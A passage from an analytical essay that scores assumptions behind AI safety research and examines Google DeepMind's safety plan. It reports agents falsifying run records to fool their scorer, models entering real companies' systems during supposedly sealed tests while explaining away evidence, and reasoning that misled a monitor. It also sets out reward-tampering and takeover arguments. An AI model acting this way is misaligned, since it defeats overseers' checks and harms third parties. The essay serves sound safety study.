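4. The next round starts from a prompt that is among the best on at least one task, which keeps the search from polishing a single overall winner.

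One prompt, for a system that searches for documents in two stages, began as a single line asking for a query and evolved into pages of advice. For instance, if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the system should search for the region next. On an eight-billion-parameter model, evolving prompts this way beat GRPO by an average of 6 per cent over six tasks, and by up to 20 per cent, with as few as one thirty-fifth of the attempts.

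Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) applies a similar idea to programs. A language model proposes changes to the code, and automatic tests determine which versions are developed further. Whole agents can also improve this way. In *Position* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised an agent that used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, after each batch of ten attempts at a task. The agent's performance rose steadily over 12 rounds, and larger revising models produced larger gains.

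The lessons are in plain language, so people can check them far more easily than a change in billions of weights. But text can also undo safety training, as when memory alone cut the coding agent's refusals by nearly half.

### What leading models still depend on

Leading language models still learn by gradient descent, in both pretraining and RL, and no leading laboratory has publicly described a flagship model trained without it. In January 2026, Abdi and colleagues described current post-training methods for language models as exclusively gradient-based. One backward pass through a network gives the slope of the loss for every parameter, whereas evolution strategies (ES) must run many altered copies of the network to estimate those slopes roughly. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that standard ES often takes substantial computing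 time.

The alternatives also build on gradient-based pretraining. The language models in these experiments, except the small whole-number model, had already learned to read, reason and write code this way. Evolved prompts probably work mainly by drawing out those abilities.

Switching to ES might also change less than it seems to. Sarkar and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of objectives and with small enough random changes, the ES update approaches the true gradient as the number of parameters grows. Some of what researchers know about gradient training could therefore apply to ES. It is less likely to apply when updates are based on 30 copies of the model, because those updates are mostly noise.

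### What safety methods need

The 2018 claim is easier to test if we sort safety methods by the access they require.

| What the method needs | Examples | If developers trained without gradients | If knowledge moved into notes and programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour alone | Test sets, monitoring of real use, auditing agents | Works as before | Works if testers run the whole system |
| Weights and activations | Interpretability, steering, unlearning | Should work on the same kind of network | Misses whatever is outside the network |
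| Gradients of the finished model | Influence functions, much adversarial training | Works only if the network's calculations are smooth | Misses whatever is outside the network |

Most of the work OpenAI described in its December account of measuring alignment requires only observing a system's behaviour. The same is true of designing objectives, since a reward or a written rule applies to what a system does.

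Methods in the middle row work on a network's weights or on its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example with three neurons. If their average activations are 0.8, 0 and 0.35 when the model processes text about cats, those numbers define a "cat" direction. A researcher can measure how active that direction is, or steer the model by adding the direction to its activations. Unlearning changes the weights so that the model can no longer supply dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen. This doesn't help if the agent's notes contain the same instructions, and in practice unlearning usually needs gradients as well.

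Influence functions estimate how much a training example contributed to an output, using the gradients of both. Adversarial training trains a model on inputs chosen to make it fail. Developers often use gradients to find these inputs, but people and other models can also write them. Some interpretability tools use gradients too. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a "Jacobian lens", which uses gradients to read the concepts a model represents in its middle layers.

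These tools need a model that has gradients, but the model need not have been trained with them. An ordinary network trained by ES still has gradients, so researchers could apply the lens to it. They could not apply it directly to Sarkar's whole-number model, because that model's outputs change in jumps.

### The growth and retreat of interpretability

The 2018 claim remains true of the work it described, but that work is now a smaller part of the field. Tens of millions of dollars have gone into interpretability, according to *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. Much of the money followed a 2023 discovery that researchers could match concepts to combinations of neurons. By 2025 researchers had become less optimistic. Different teams mapped the concepts in the same model differently, and lie detectors based on these maps generally did no better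 than simpler ones.

Two leading teams then lowered their ambitions. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems on which progress can be measured. Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now gives more weight to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

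This change does not make safety research less dependent on access to weights. One of Lindsey's reasons for it is that behavioural methods may be getting weaker, because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors that work by translating internal activity into text, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

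*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to do this translation. One copy of the model turns an activation into a description, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and RL trains both to make the reconstruction accurate. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it. Nothing in the training directly rewards a truthful description, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

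Some researchers think the retreat came too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most individual neurons in even the largest models. From a preliminary audit of one model, he estimates that about 90 per cent of its neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity) have one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi considers the work solid but overstated in some ways. Even if researchers understood every neuron, they would still have to explain how billions of connections combine to produce a decision. Cammarata also found that ordinary improvements to the architecture of an old image model raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer from almost none to at least 99 per cent, with no change in its size or training data. So at least this kind of safety work depends heavily on architecture.

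### Separate judgements on gradients and parameters

Safety research's reliance on gradient-based learning is about 4 out of 10. If developers trained the same kinds of network by evolution, most tests and interpretability tools should still work, but researchers would have to recheck what they know about how training leads to reward hacking and forgetting. The score would be nearer 6 if models no longer had usable gradients. The likelihood that the assumption holds is 9 out of 10, and there is perhaps a 95 per cent chance that developers will still train the leading public models mostly by gradient descent at the end of 2028. Google DeepMind's decision to limit its 2025 safety plan to systems trained this way therefore looks reasonable for the next few years.

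Safety research relies more on the assumption that models are parametric, at about 6 out of 10, because researchers working on interpretability, steering and unlearning all assume that the knowledge that matters is in the weights. The likelihood that this assumption holds is 9 out of 10 for the language model itself, whose number of parameters stays fixed in use. It is no more than 2 out of 10 for a whole agent with notes, saved programs and evolving prompts, since its knowledge can grow with every task.

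## A clear boundary between the agent and its environment

Part of an agent's knowledge is held in notes and programs, which are computer files that the agent, other programs and people can all change. This conflicts with the assumption of a clear boundary between agent and environment, which the audience added to Gauthier's list in 2018. Krakovna thought that safety research relies heavily on this assumption and that it was moderately likely to hold.

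In the standard picture, the agent sends an action at each step, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. Nothing else passes between them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* likewise separates the user, the reward model, the agent and the environment, which exchange only feedback, actions, observations and rewards. In this picture, an office-cleaning robot can break a vase, but nothing in the office can damage its ability to plan, and it cannot reach the program that computes its reward.

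### An agent outside its world

AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, is the purest example. It chooses its action at step k, looking ahead to step m, by the rule

aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

Each "max" covers the possible actions at one step, and the Σ after it covers the observations and rewards that might follow. The last Σ covers computer programs q, each a possible explanation of the world. The calculation works as follows:

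1. AIXI considers every program that, given its past actions, would have produced exactly the observations and rewards it has received.
2. It gives each program the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. A program ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much.
3. It uses the weighted programs to predict the total reward from each course of action, then takes the first step of the best one.

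No computer could run AIXI, because the calculation covers infinitely many programs and there is no general way to work out what they will all do. It still illustrates what a clear boundary between agent and environment leaves out. One of the programs could simulate a world in which an anvil crushes a computer, but AIXI has no way to represent that computer as itself, so its calculation assumes that it will go on choosing actions after the anvil lands. The later "max" terms also assume that it will always choose by the same rule, so the calculation ignores the possibility that damage or an edit might change how it thinks.

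Hutter and two colleagues partly repaired this in 2016 by treating the end of all observations as death, with zero reward from then on. Whether AIXI avoids death then depends on an arbitrary choice of reward scale, because if every step of life earns a negative reward, dying gives it a higher total.

### Agents that are part of the world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game, seeing only the screen and acting only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no fixed inputs and outputs, is smaller than the world she has to understand, can alter herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

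Even choosing an action becomes hard to define for Emmy. A standard agent compares actions by calculating what would probably happen after each. But if Emmy knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take action A, the probability of action B is zero, and calculating what follows from B means dividing zero by zero.

In one example, an agent that wants as much money as possible can take $5 or $10. It looks for a proof that the $5 pays better, and takes the $10 if it cannot find one. Given enough time, it takes the $5, because it can prove the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". If the agent proved this, it would take the $5, which makes the first half true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So a proof of the statement would make it true, and the agent can prove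 that much. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove the statement itself.

Language models don't choose actions by searching for proofs, so this is not a prediction of how a product will fail. Demski and Garrabrant say they are trying to understand agents like Emmy and do not expect anyone to run such idealized models. They argue that approximating AIXI with less computation would not be enough for an embedded agent, because it faces problems that AIXI doesn't.

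### Probability without the right hypothesis

The last item on Gauthier's list was probabilistic inference, and Krakovna could not say what the alternative would be. Embedded agency is a reason to want one. Bayesian reasoning assigns a probability to each hypothesis in a set, then shifts probability towards those that predict the evidence better. Many of its guarantees require realizability, meaning that the true world is one of the hypotheses and starts with a probability above zero.

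Suppose the cleaning robot considers only two possibilities, that a meeting room is free on one third of days or on two thirds, when it is actually free on half. Each free day doubles the odds in favour of two thirds, and each busy day halves them. After 100 days, a surplus of ten free or busy days is ordinary, which gives the robot odds of about a thousand to one in favour of a wrong answer. Later the surplus will reverse and the robot will become just as sure of the other wrong answer, and it will keep switching between the two forever.

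Even without realizability, if a hypothesis starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the robot's predictions are guaranteed never to be more than about 10 bits worse in total than that hypothesis's own. But this doesn't ensure good predictions when every hypothesis is poor. Demski and Garrabrant point out that, without realizability, estimates of averages and hidden causes can also be badly wrong, and the known proofs that AIXI acts well no longer apply.

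An agent smaller than the world cannot ensure realizability. A complete model of the office would have to include the robot, and therefore the model itself. People may also react to the robot's predictions. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road whose builders will read the map and build something else.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, replaces the single probability distribution in each hypothesis with a set of them. The agent picks the policy with the best worst case:

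choose π to maximise min E_P[U | π], over all distributions P in the set K

where U is how well things turn out. Suppose the robot can take a corridor, which leads to ten dirty rooms if the staff have left it clear and to none if they have blocked it, or a lift, which always leads to four. It knows only that the chance of a clear corridor is between 0.2 and 0.9. A Bayesian robot that settled on 0.55 would expect 5.5 rooms from the corridor and take it. An infra-Bayesian robot would note that the corridor might average only two rooms, and take the lift.

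The advantage is that a hypothesis can describe part of the world precisely and leave the rest unspecified. For example, the hypothesis "the lift always works, and the staff may do anything" can be true even if the robot could never simulate the staff. The true world only has to fall within one of the sets, which is a far weaker requirement than realizability.

The drawback of planning for the worst case is that it makes the agent cautious. If the sets are too wide, almost every plan has a terrible worst case, and the agent has little reason to prefer one to another. Updating is also more complicated, because the agent's later choices may contradict its original plan unless it keeps track of how it would have done in situations that never arose. The agent also judges the worst case by its own objective, so a robot with a bad objective would still pursue it, though cautiously. Infra-Bayesianism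 is an answer to Krakovna's question about what an alternative might look like, but it is still mostly mathematics.

### An argument that lists its assumptions

The boundary also protects the reward, since an agent outside its world cannot interfere with the signal that scores it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a real agent would interfere with it. They imagine a box that displays how good the state of the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent could conclude that its reward is the number on the box, as the designers intended, or that it is the number the camera sees. Its past observations fit both explanations equally well.

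The agent can test this by holding up paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.5, the agent has 1,000 steps left, and it estimates a 10 per cent chance that its reward depends only on what the camera records. The expected gain is 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 50 points, and the agent loses at most one point by testing. If the test works, the agent has reason to keep the paper there and stop anyone from removing it.

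The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as people do.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the goal its designers meant over the one about the physical signal.
4. Finding out which goal is right costs little, whichever one is right.
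5. With a rich enough set of actions, anything that theory cannot rule out is probably possible.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable one at any contest that it is possible to win.

Followers of Alex Turner, who argued that reward does not automatically become a system's goal, accept that such an agent could form the hypothesis about the camera but deny that it would care, just as a monk may know that a drug would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it. Cohen replied that the first assumption is that the agent will form these hypotheses, including ones about where reward comes from, not merely that it could. He argued that if the agent then revises its idea of success to fit the rewards it observes, its deeper motives make no difference.

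That reply works for an agent built like AIXI, which plans to maximize predicted reward, but it doesn't show that training produces such an agent. A language model in ordinary use receives no reward, although the tests on OpenAI's o3 suggest that training can make a model aim for what a grader rewards.

The third assumption also looks weaker for language models, because they learn what people usually mean before anyone rewards them. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that the fifth fails when a system can take only a few restricted actions. Internet access, however, gives a system many more. On the sixth, Cohen does not expect AI that is only at human level to win a contest against humanity.

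Cohen and Hutter concluded in The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced RL agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. One reader replied that the assumptions might lead to interference with the reward but did not obviously lead to catastrophe. The missing step between the two is that a long-term planner can always use more resources to make its reward slightly more secure. Because the assumptions are explicit, critics can say which step they reject, and Cohen could estimate the probability of each way to avoid the conclusion. Even with estimates meant to be optimistic, Cohen put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 35 per cent if developers build general AI by 2070.

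Cohen and colleagues also discuss remedies and their concerns about each. The remedies include agents that plan only a short way ahead, agents that imitate people, and agents that avoid risk and so might never try the piece of paper.

### Taking the reward out of reach

Reward tampering means interfering with the process that produces the reward. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, by Everitt, Hutter, Krakovna and colleagues, examines when an agent has a reason to tamper. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes a remedy called current-RF optimization, in which an agent judges its plans by its current reward function, even if a plan would change that function.

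Suppose a robot has ten steps and earns a point for each step it spends cleaning. It could instead spend one step editing its reward function so that every later step earns 100 points whatever it does. An ordinary RL agent would make the edit, because that earns 900 points instead of 10. Under current-RF optimization, the robot scores the plan with its current reward function. It expects that it would have no reason to clean after the edit, so the plan scores zero.

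This does not stop the robot from covering its camera, because doing so falsifies the reward function's input without changing the function. It can also make the robot resist a legitimate correction, since a new objective looks worse by its current standard. Designers can remove the incentive to resist by having the robot ignore how a change of objective would affect its later choices.

Agents have already attempted tampering in practice. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that some of the OpenAI agents on the bulletin board behind the July attack on Hugging Face had falsified small parts of their own run records to deceive the program that scored them.

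### Sealed tests that were open

One way to enforce the boundary is to seal the test environment. In July 2026 Anthropic searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs for signs that models had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In September Anthropic added a fourth, from January, which the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others of similar severity. In all four incidents, the developers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in an environment built by Irregular left the connection open.

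The models in the first three incidents interpreted their situation differently:

| Model | What it concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company, but part of the exercise | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Its surroundings were simulated | Continued |
| Internal research model | It was using a copy of the whole internet, until it realised late in the run that the systems were real | Stopped |

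In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models arguably had good reason to think everything was simulated. In September, it withdrew that judgement and called the behaviour misaligned. It found that models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that their surroundings were real, and had pursued the task recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned exercise.

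The revised assessment rests partly on reruns. When researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through and gave it clearer signs that it was on the real internet, it behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to take the evidence as real. The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it continued in most of its reruns.

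Anthropic found no single cause. It suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures are hard to interpret because a model that concludes it is in a simulation during this test is correct.

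Mythos 5's written reasoning that nothing was real also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions in the real incident. When researchers hid the reasoning, the system flagged about half. Readable reasoning is therefore less useful for oversight when the model is mistaken about its situation.

Meta disclosed a similar incident in August, and Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes it to a configuration error. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, during a test in which a fictional target shared its name with a real business. Google said the model had "acted appropriately" and stopped each time it recognised that the systems were real, but outside observers called the incident a serious failure of containment, according to Rediff's *Google Gemini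 hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026).

Irregular said that the breaches disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were all part of one issue. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, therefore reads them as a problem with one supplier, in which the models did what the exercise asked and the containment was missing. That is a good reason not to count the four companies as independent pieces of evidence. The missing containment explains how the models got out, but not why Mythos 5 kept going. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, adds that the laboratories and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, according to a person familiar with the matter. The boundary therefore rested mainly on what each side assumed about the other.

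A better-sealed environment would have prevented these incidents, but environments can't always be sealed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access. Agents in ordinary use often need internet access to be useful.

### How much of the boundary is left

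Krakovna was right about how much the field relies on this assumption. That reliance rates 8 out of 10, because sealed tests, reward models, permission systems and most RL theory all assume that developers know where a system ends and what it can reach. The likelihood that the assumption holds is about 8 out of 10 for a chatbot without tools, but only 2 out of 10 for an agent that can run code on a connected computer. Krakovna's rating of "moderately likely" was therefore too generous for such agents, which are the systems that matter most. There is perhaps a 90 per cent chance that a leading laboratory will disclose another case by the end of 2028 in which a model reached outside systems from a test meant to be sealed.

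Realizability, the assumption that an agent's hypotheses include the truth, needs separate scores. It is false for any system that works in the real world, so its likelihood of holding is at most 1 out of 10. Reliance on it is only about 2 out of 10, because researchers who test language models never assumed it. The fact that it is false matters mainly to people who hope to prove that an agent is safe.

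## Google DeepMind's safety plan and its assumption that the paradigm continues

Gauthier had to infer the field's assumptions from how researchers worked, but Google DeepMind has since written down some of its own. In April 2025 Shah and colleagues published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the company's plan for preventing AI from seriously harming humanity. The plan covers AI that does at least as well as 99 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It concentrates on misuse, where a person directs a system to cause harm, and misalignment, where a system knowingly causes harm that its developers did not intend.

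### Five stated assumptions

| Assumption | Meaning | Consequence for the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Paradigm continuation | Developers will go on building the most advanced AI in much the same way for the foreseeable future | Safety methods should fit current ways of training |
| No human ceiling | AI will not stop improving once it matches the best people | People cannot supervise it alone, so AI has to help |
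| Uncertain timelines | Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible | Developers should be able to apply the methods at short notice |
| Accelerating improvement | AI that does research could speed up the creation of better AI | AI may have to do more of the safety research too |
| Approximate continuity | Ability grows without large jumps as computing power and research effort grow | Researchers can test as they go and leave distant dangers until later |

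The last assumption is about how AI progress relates to inputs such as research effort, rather than to calendar time. If automated researchers did ten years' work in one year, AI could improve enormously in that year and the assumption would still hold.

The team explains what follows from each assumption, so outsiders can check the reasoning. But the plan's extended abstract, which is all that many people will read, lists only four of the five assumptions. It leaves out paradigm continuation, the one whose failure would damage the plan most, and mentions the current paradigm only in passing.

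The full text also makes assumptions beyond the five. For example, the defence against misuse assumes that dangerous abilities will appear in leading models from a few large developers. If those abilities came instead from combining several parts that anyone could copy, protecting one part would achieve little, because an attacker could rebuild that part without the protection.

### A loose definition and a narrower scope

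Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm by three ideas:

- Scale: developers use ever more computing power and data.
- Learning and search: systems gain abilities by learning from data and by searching through possible answers.
- Algorithmic innovation: better methods get more out of the same computing power and data.

They also include the tools and surrounding software that turn a language model into an agent.

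In episode 45 of the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan asked Samuel Albanie, one of the co-authors, what would fall outside this definition. Albanie said that giving up transformers would not break the assumption, and that evolutionary algorithms would in some sense fit it too. Uploaded human brains would break it, as would rule-based expert systems that used no learning or search. He found it hard to think of other good examples.

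Filan pointed out that a more specific assumption is harder to believe but justifies more research. The plan's assumption is loose but its scope is narrower, since Shah and colleagues say elsewhere that they focus on foundation models (large general-purpose models, such as LLMs) that gain their abilities through gradient descent. If evolution strategies replaced gradient descent, the assumption would still hold, but the new systems would fall outside that scope. Evidence that learning and search will last therefore supports the plan less than it first appears to. The 2018 forecast about RL had the same weakness.

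### Two objections and six claims

The assumption could turn out false in two ways. Progress could slow to a crawl before AI became dangerous, or a new paradigm could replace the current one. The first three of the following claims are meant to answer the first objection, and the other three the second:

1. Growth in computing power, data and algorithmic efficiency has driven AI progress so far.
2. All three can plausibly keep growing at recent rates for another five years.
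3. This growth will continue to make AI more capable.
4. The current paradigm has a large head start in money and expertise.
5. While it keeps delivering progress, there is less incentive to invest in alternatives.
6. No mature alternative shows similar promise.

The evidence for the first two claims is largely numerical. Developers increased the computing power of their largest training runs about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. About every eight months, better algorithms halved the computing power that a language model needs to reach a given level of performance. If both trends lasted five more years, computing power would grow by a factor of 4⁵, or about 1,000, and efficiency by a factor of 2^(60/8), or about 180. Together, these would increase effective computing power roughly 185,000-fold. Shah and colleagues also cite a study by Epoch AI, which found that electricity, chips and data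 would probably not prevent a training run in 2030 with 10,000 times the computing power of GPT-4's. They are less certain of the third claim.

The fourth claim is a version of Vishal's argument from resources. The cost of training leading models rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2024, and AI courses on the teaching site Coursera attracted 6.8 million enrolments in 2023. The team concedes that rising costs make a cheaper alternative more attractive, which counts against the fifth claim. They also say their argument for the sixth is not decisive, because history contains many paradigm shifts.

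If progress stalled, much of the team's research would matter less, but so would the dangers it addresses. If a new paradigm replaced the current one, the team admits that many of its plans "will no longer be appropriate" and that it would have to reconsider its whole approach.

A stall is riskier than the team suggests because it could also lead to the current paradigm being replaced. The fifth claim holds only while that paradigm keeps producing progress. If progress stopped, investors would have more reason to fund alternatives, and safety researchers who had relaxed during the lull would be poorly prepared for a new paradigm.

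The time horizon is another weak point. Shah and colleagues' argument that the current paradigm will continue covers only the period up to 2030, though they expect the paradigm to last longer. But they also find it plausible that AI will greatly accelerate research, and five years of automated research might produce as many new ideas as several decades of human work, including ideas for a different paradigm.

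Filan suggested a rough check that uses only the paradigm's age. Laplace's rule of succession treats every possible yearly chance of a shift as equally likely at the start. After n years without a shift, it gives

P(no shift in the next k years) = (n + 1) / (n + k + 1)

If the paradigm began in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet set off the boom in deep learning, n is 14 at the end of 2026. The chance that it lasts to the end of 2030 is then 15/19, or 79 per cent. If it began with GPT-3 in 2020, the chance is 7/11, or 64 per cent. The rule doesn't use anything known about money, expertise or rival methods, so these figures are only a starting point.

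### Dangers left for later

Shah and colleagues postpone work on dangers that no foreseeable improvement in AI would produce. Postponing it depends on the continuity assumption. If AI's abilities grow without large jumps, researchers should see each danger coming in time to prepare.

Google DeepMind's plan defers goal drift, in which a system's goals change as it learns during use. Suppose a cleaning robot thinks of dirt as visible stains and then learns about bacteria. It now has to decide what "clean" means, and may conclude that it should soak the kitchen in bleach. Researchers call it an ontological crisis when a system replaces the concepts in which its goal was defined. The plan does cover goal misgeneralization, which doesn't involve learning during use.

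The team put off work on goal drift for two reasons. First, models seemed far too weak at learning new things in use, and the team cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Second, the transformer design that lets developers train models on huge amounts of text in parallel also limits how much step-by-step reasoning the models can do, so reasoning powerful enough to change a system's goals might require a new architecture. Shah and colleagues added that it was important to keep monitoring how well models learn in use. This is a signpost in RAND's planning method, but they set no threshold for it.

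Google DeepMind also put off dealing with systems that edit their own weights. It expected AI to speed up AI research by doing the same kinds of work as human researchers, and this has held up fairly well. For example, OpenAI said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol did a researcher's job when it "autonomously post-trained" a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, according to Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Self-editing is still mainly experimental, as in Irregular's test.

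The third deferral is superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Nobody can yet list what such a system could do, so the team cannot design defences against it. They hope that each generation of AI will help to align the next, an approach they call bootstrapping. This requires the earlier generation to be aligned. Monitoring might stop a misaligned system from causing severe harm, but it would not make the system do safety research as well as it can. People would also struggle to detect sabotage in research that is new and difficult to verify.

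### What the ARC-AGI results change

ARC-AGI is no longer good evidence that models learn poorly while in use. Its first two versions ask a system to work out a visual rule from a few examples. Alberto reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90 per cent on both. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8 per cent on the second version in November 2026, according to ARC Prize figures that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in the annual ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24.03 to 91.25 per cent in a year.

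The third version, launched in March 2026, puts an agent in a series of simple games without telling it the rules or the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that at launch the score for each level was

(human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. An agent that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 therefore gets only 1 per cent. People solved all the games, but every leading model scored below 1 per cent.

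OpenAI's models then improved very quickly. The scores depend on how much a model can retain from earlier steps. In July, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the official set-up discarded the model's reasoning after every action, while OpenAI's kept it and summarised older material. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard set-up let a model carry forward notes it had selected, and an adapted set-up also preserved its reasoning between steps.

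| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

How models played also changed. In the spring, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its sixth step in one game that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. It never inferred that it had to line up the bucket and then dip it. By September, GPT-6 Astra was writing the rules of unfamiliar games in logical form and inventing its own shorthand to plan moves. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

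For goal drift, the adapted scores matter more than the standard ones. François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, considers general-purpose settings fair if they were not developed for the test and all of the developer's API users can use them. If customers can run a model with its reasoning intact, it can also learn from that reasoning in real work.

These results remove the main evidence for the team's first reason for deferring work on goal drift. The second reason is harder to judge because reports that GPT-6 Astra uses a looped architecture are still rumours.

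ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently an agent discovers and reaches the goal of each game. The score does not depend on whether the agent becomes less honest or less willing to refuse harmful requests as it plays, so the results do not show that learning changes a model's goals. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize also points out that its games are closed and deterministic, unlike the real world.

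A direct test of goal drift would measure a model's refusals and priorities, let it work for days on something unfamiliar, and then measure them again. Shao and colleagues came fairly close with the coding agent whose memory nearly halved its refusals, although nothing it had learned would change its understanding of the world. Behaviour can evidently drift without the powerful kind of learning that the DeepMind team was waiting for, so work on goal drift should no longer be deferred.

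### How likely the paradigm is to continue

Many AI researchers doubted in 2025 that current methods would be enough to reach AGI. In a survey of 475 people for a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI (quoted in O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*).

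About two thirds of the 475 respondents worked mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. They could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55 per cent chose reasoning and 31 per cent chose AI with a physical body. If a similar proportion chose the questions on AGI, the 76 per cent figure is based on roughly 150 to 260 people who were interested enough to answer.

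The result also conflicts less with the DeepMind plan than it seems to, because Shah and colleagues count new algorithms as part of the paradigm. Someone could believe that scaling alone will fail and still expect the paradigm to continue. The survey's answers on reasoning are a stronger challenge to the plan. Of those who answered that question, 61.8 per cent thought that symbolic techniques, which work with explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of the methods for reaching human-level reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's logical notation for games gives this view some support, but the model developed that notation itself.

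ARC-AGI-3 scores have risen since the survey, which weakens the case that progress will soon stall. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may later say AGI was created around that time, according to Live Science.

In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, Marcus accepted that Astra was excellent at some kinds of mathematics but argued that this need not carry over to other abilities. Software can check a proof and generate endless practice problems, but it cannot do the same for a military strategy. This difference is a good reason not to treat skill in mathematics as proof of general ability. It is less convincing as an explanation of ARC-AGI-3, which gives models unfamiliar games without instructions, because games are also easy to score.

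O'Donovan and colleagues published a much larger survey in March 2026, but its 4,260 responses date from June and July 2024, so more recent evidence would still help. They also object to asking researchers for predictions, because this hides the uncertainty and variety of opinion in the field.

Paradigm continuation, as Shah and colleagues define it, has perhaps a 95 per cent chance of holding to the end of 2030. That is well above estimates based on the paradigm's age, because progress has not slowed and no rival is close. There is a lower chance, about 85 per cent, that the most capable systems will still be foundation models trained mainly by gradient descent. The plan's reliance on this narrower condition rates 8 out of 10 rather than higher because some of its security measures could carry over to other kinds of system. The main reason for doubt is automated research. According to thezvi's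 *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and later models may be better at finding alternatives to the methods that produced them.

### A duty to state assumptions

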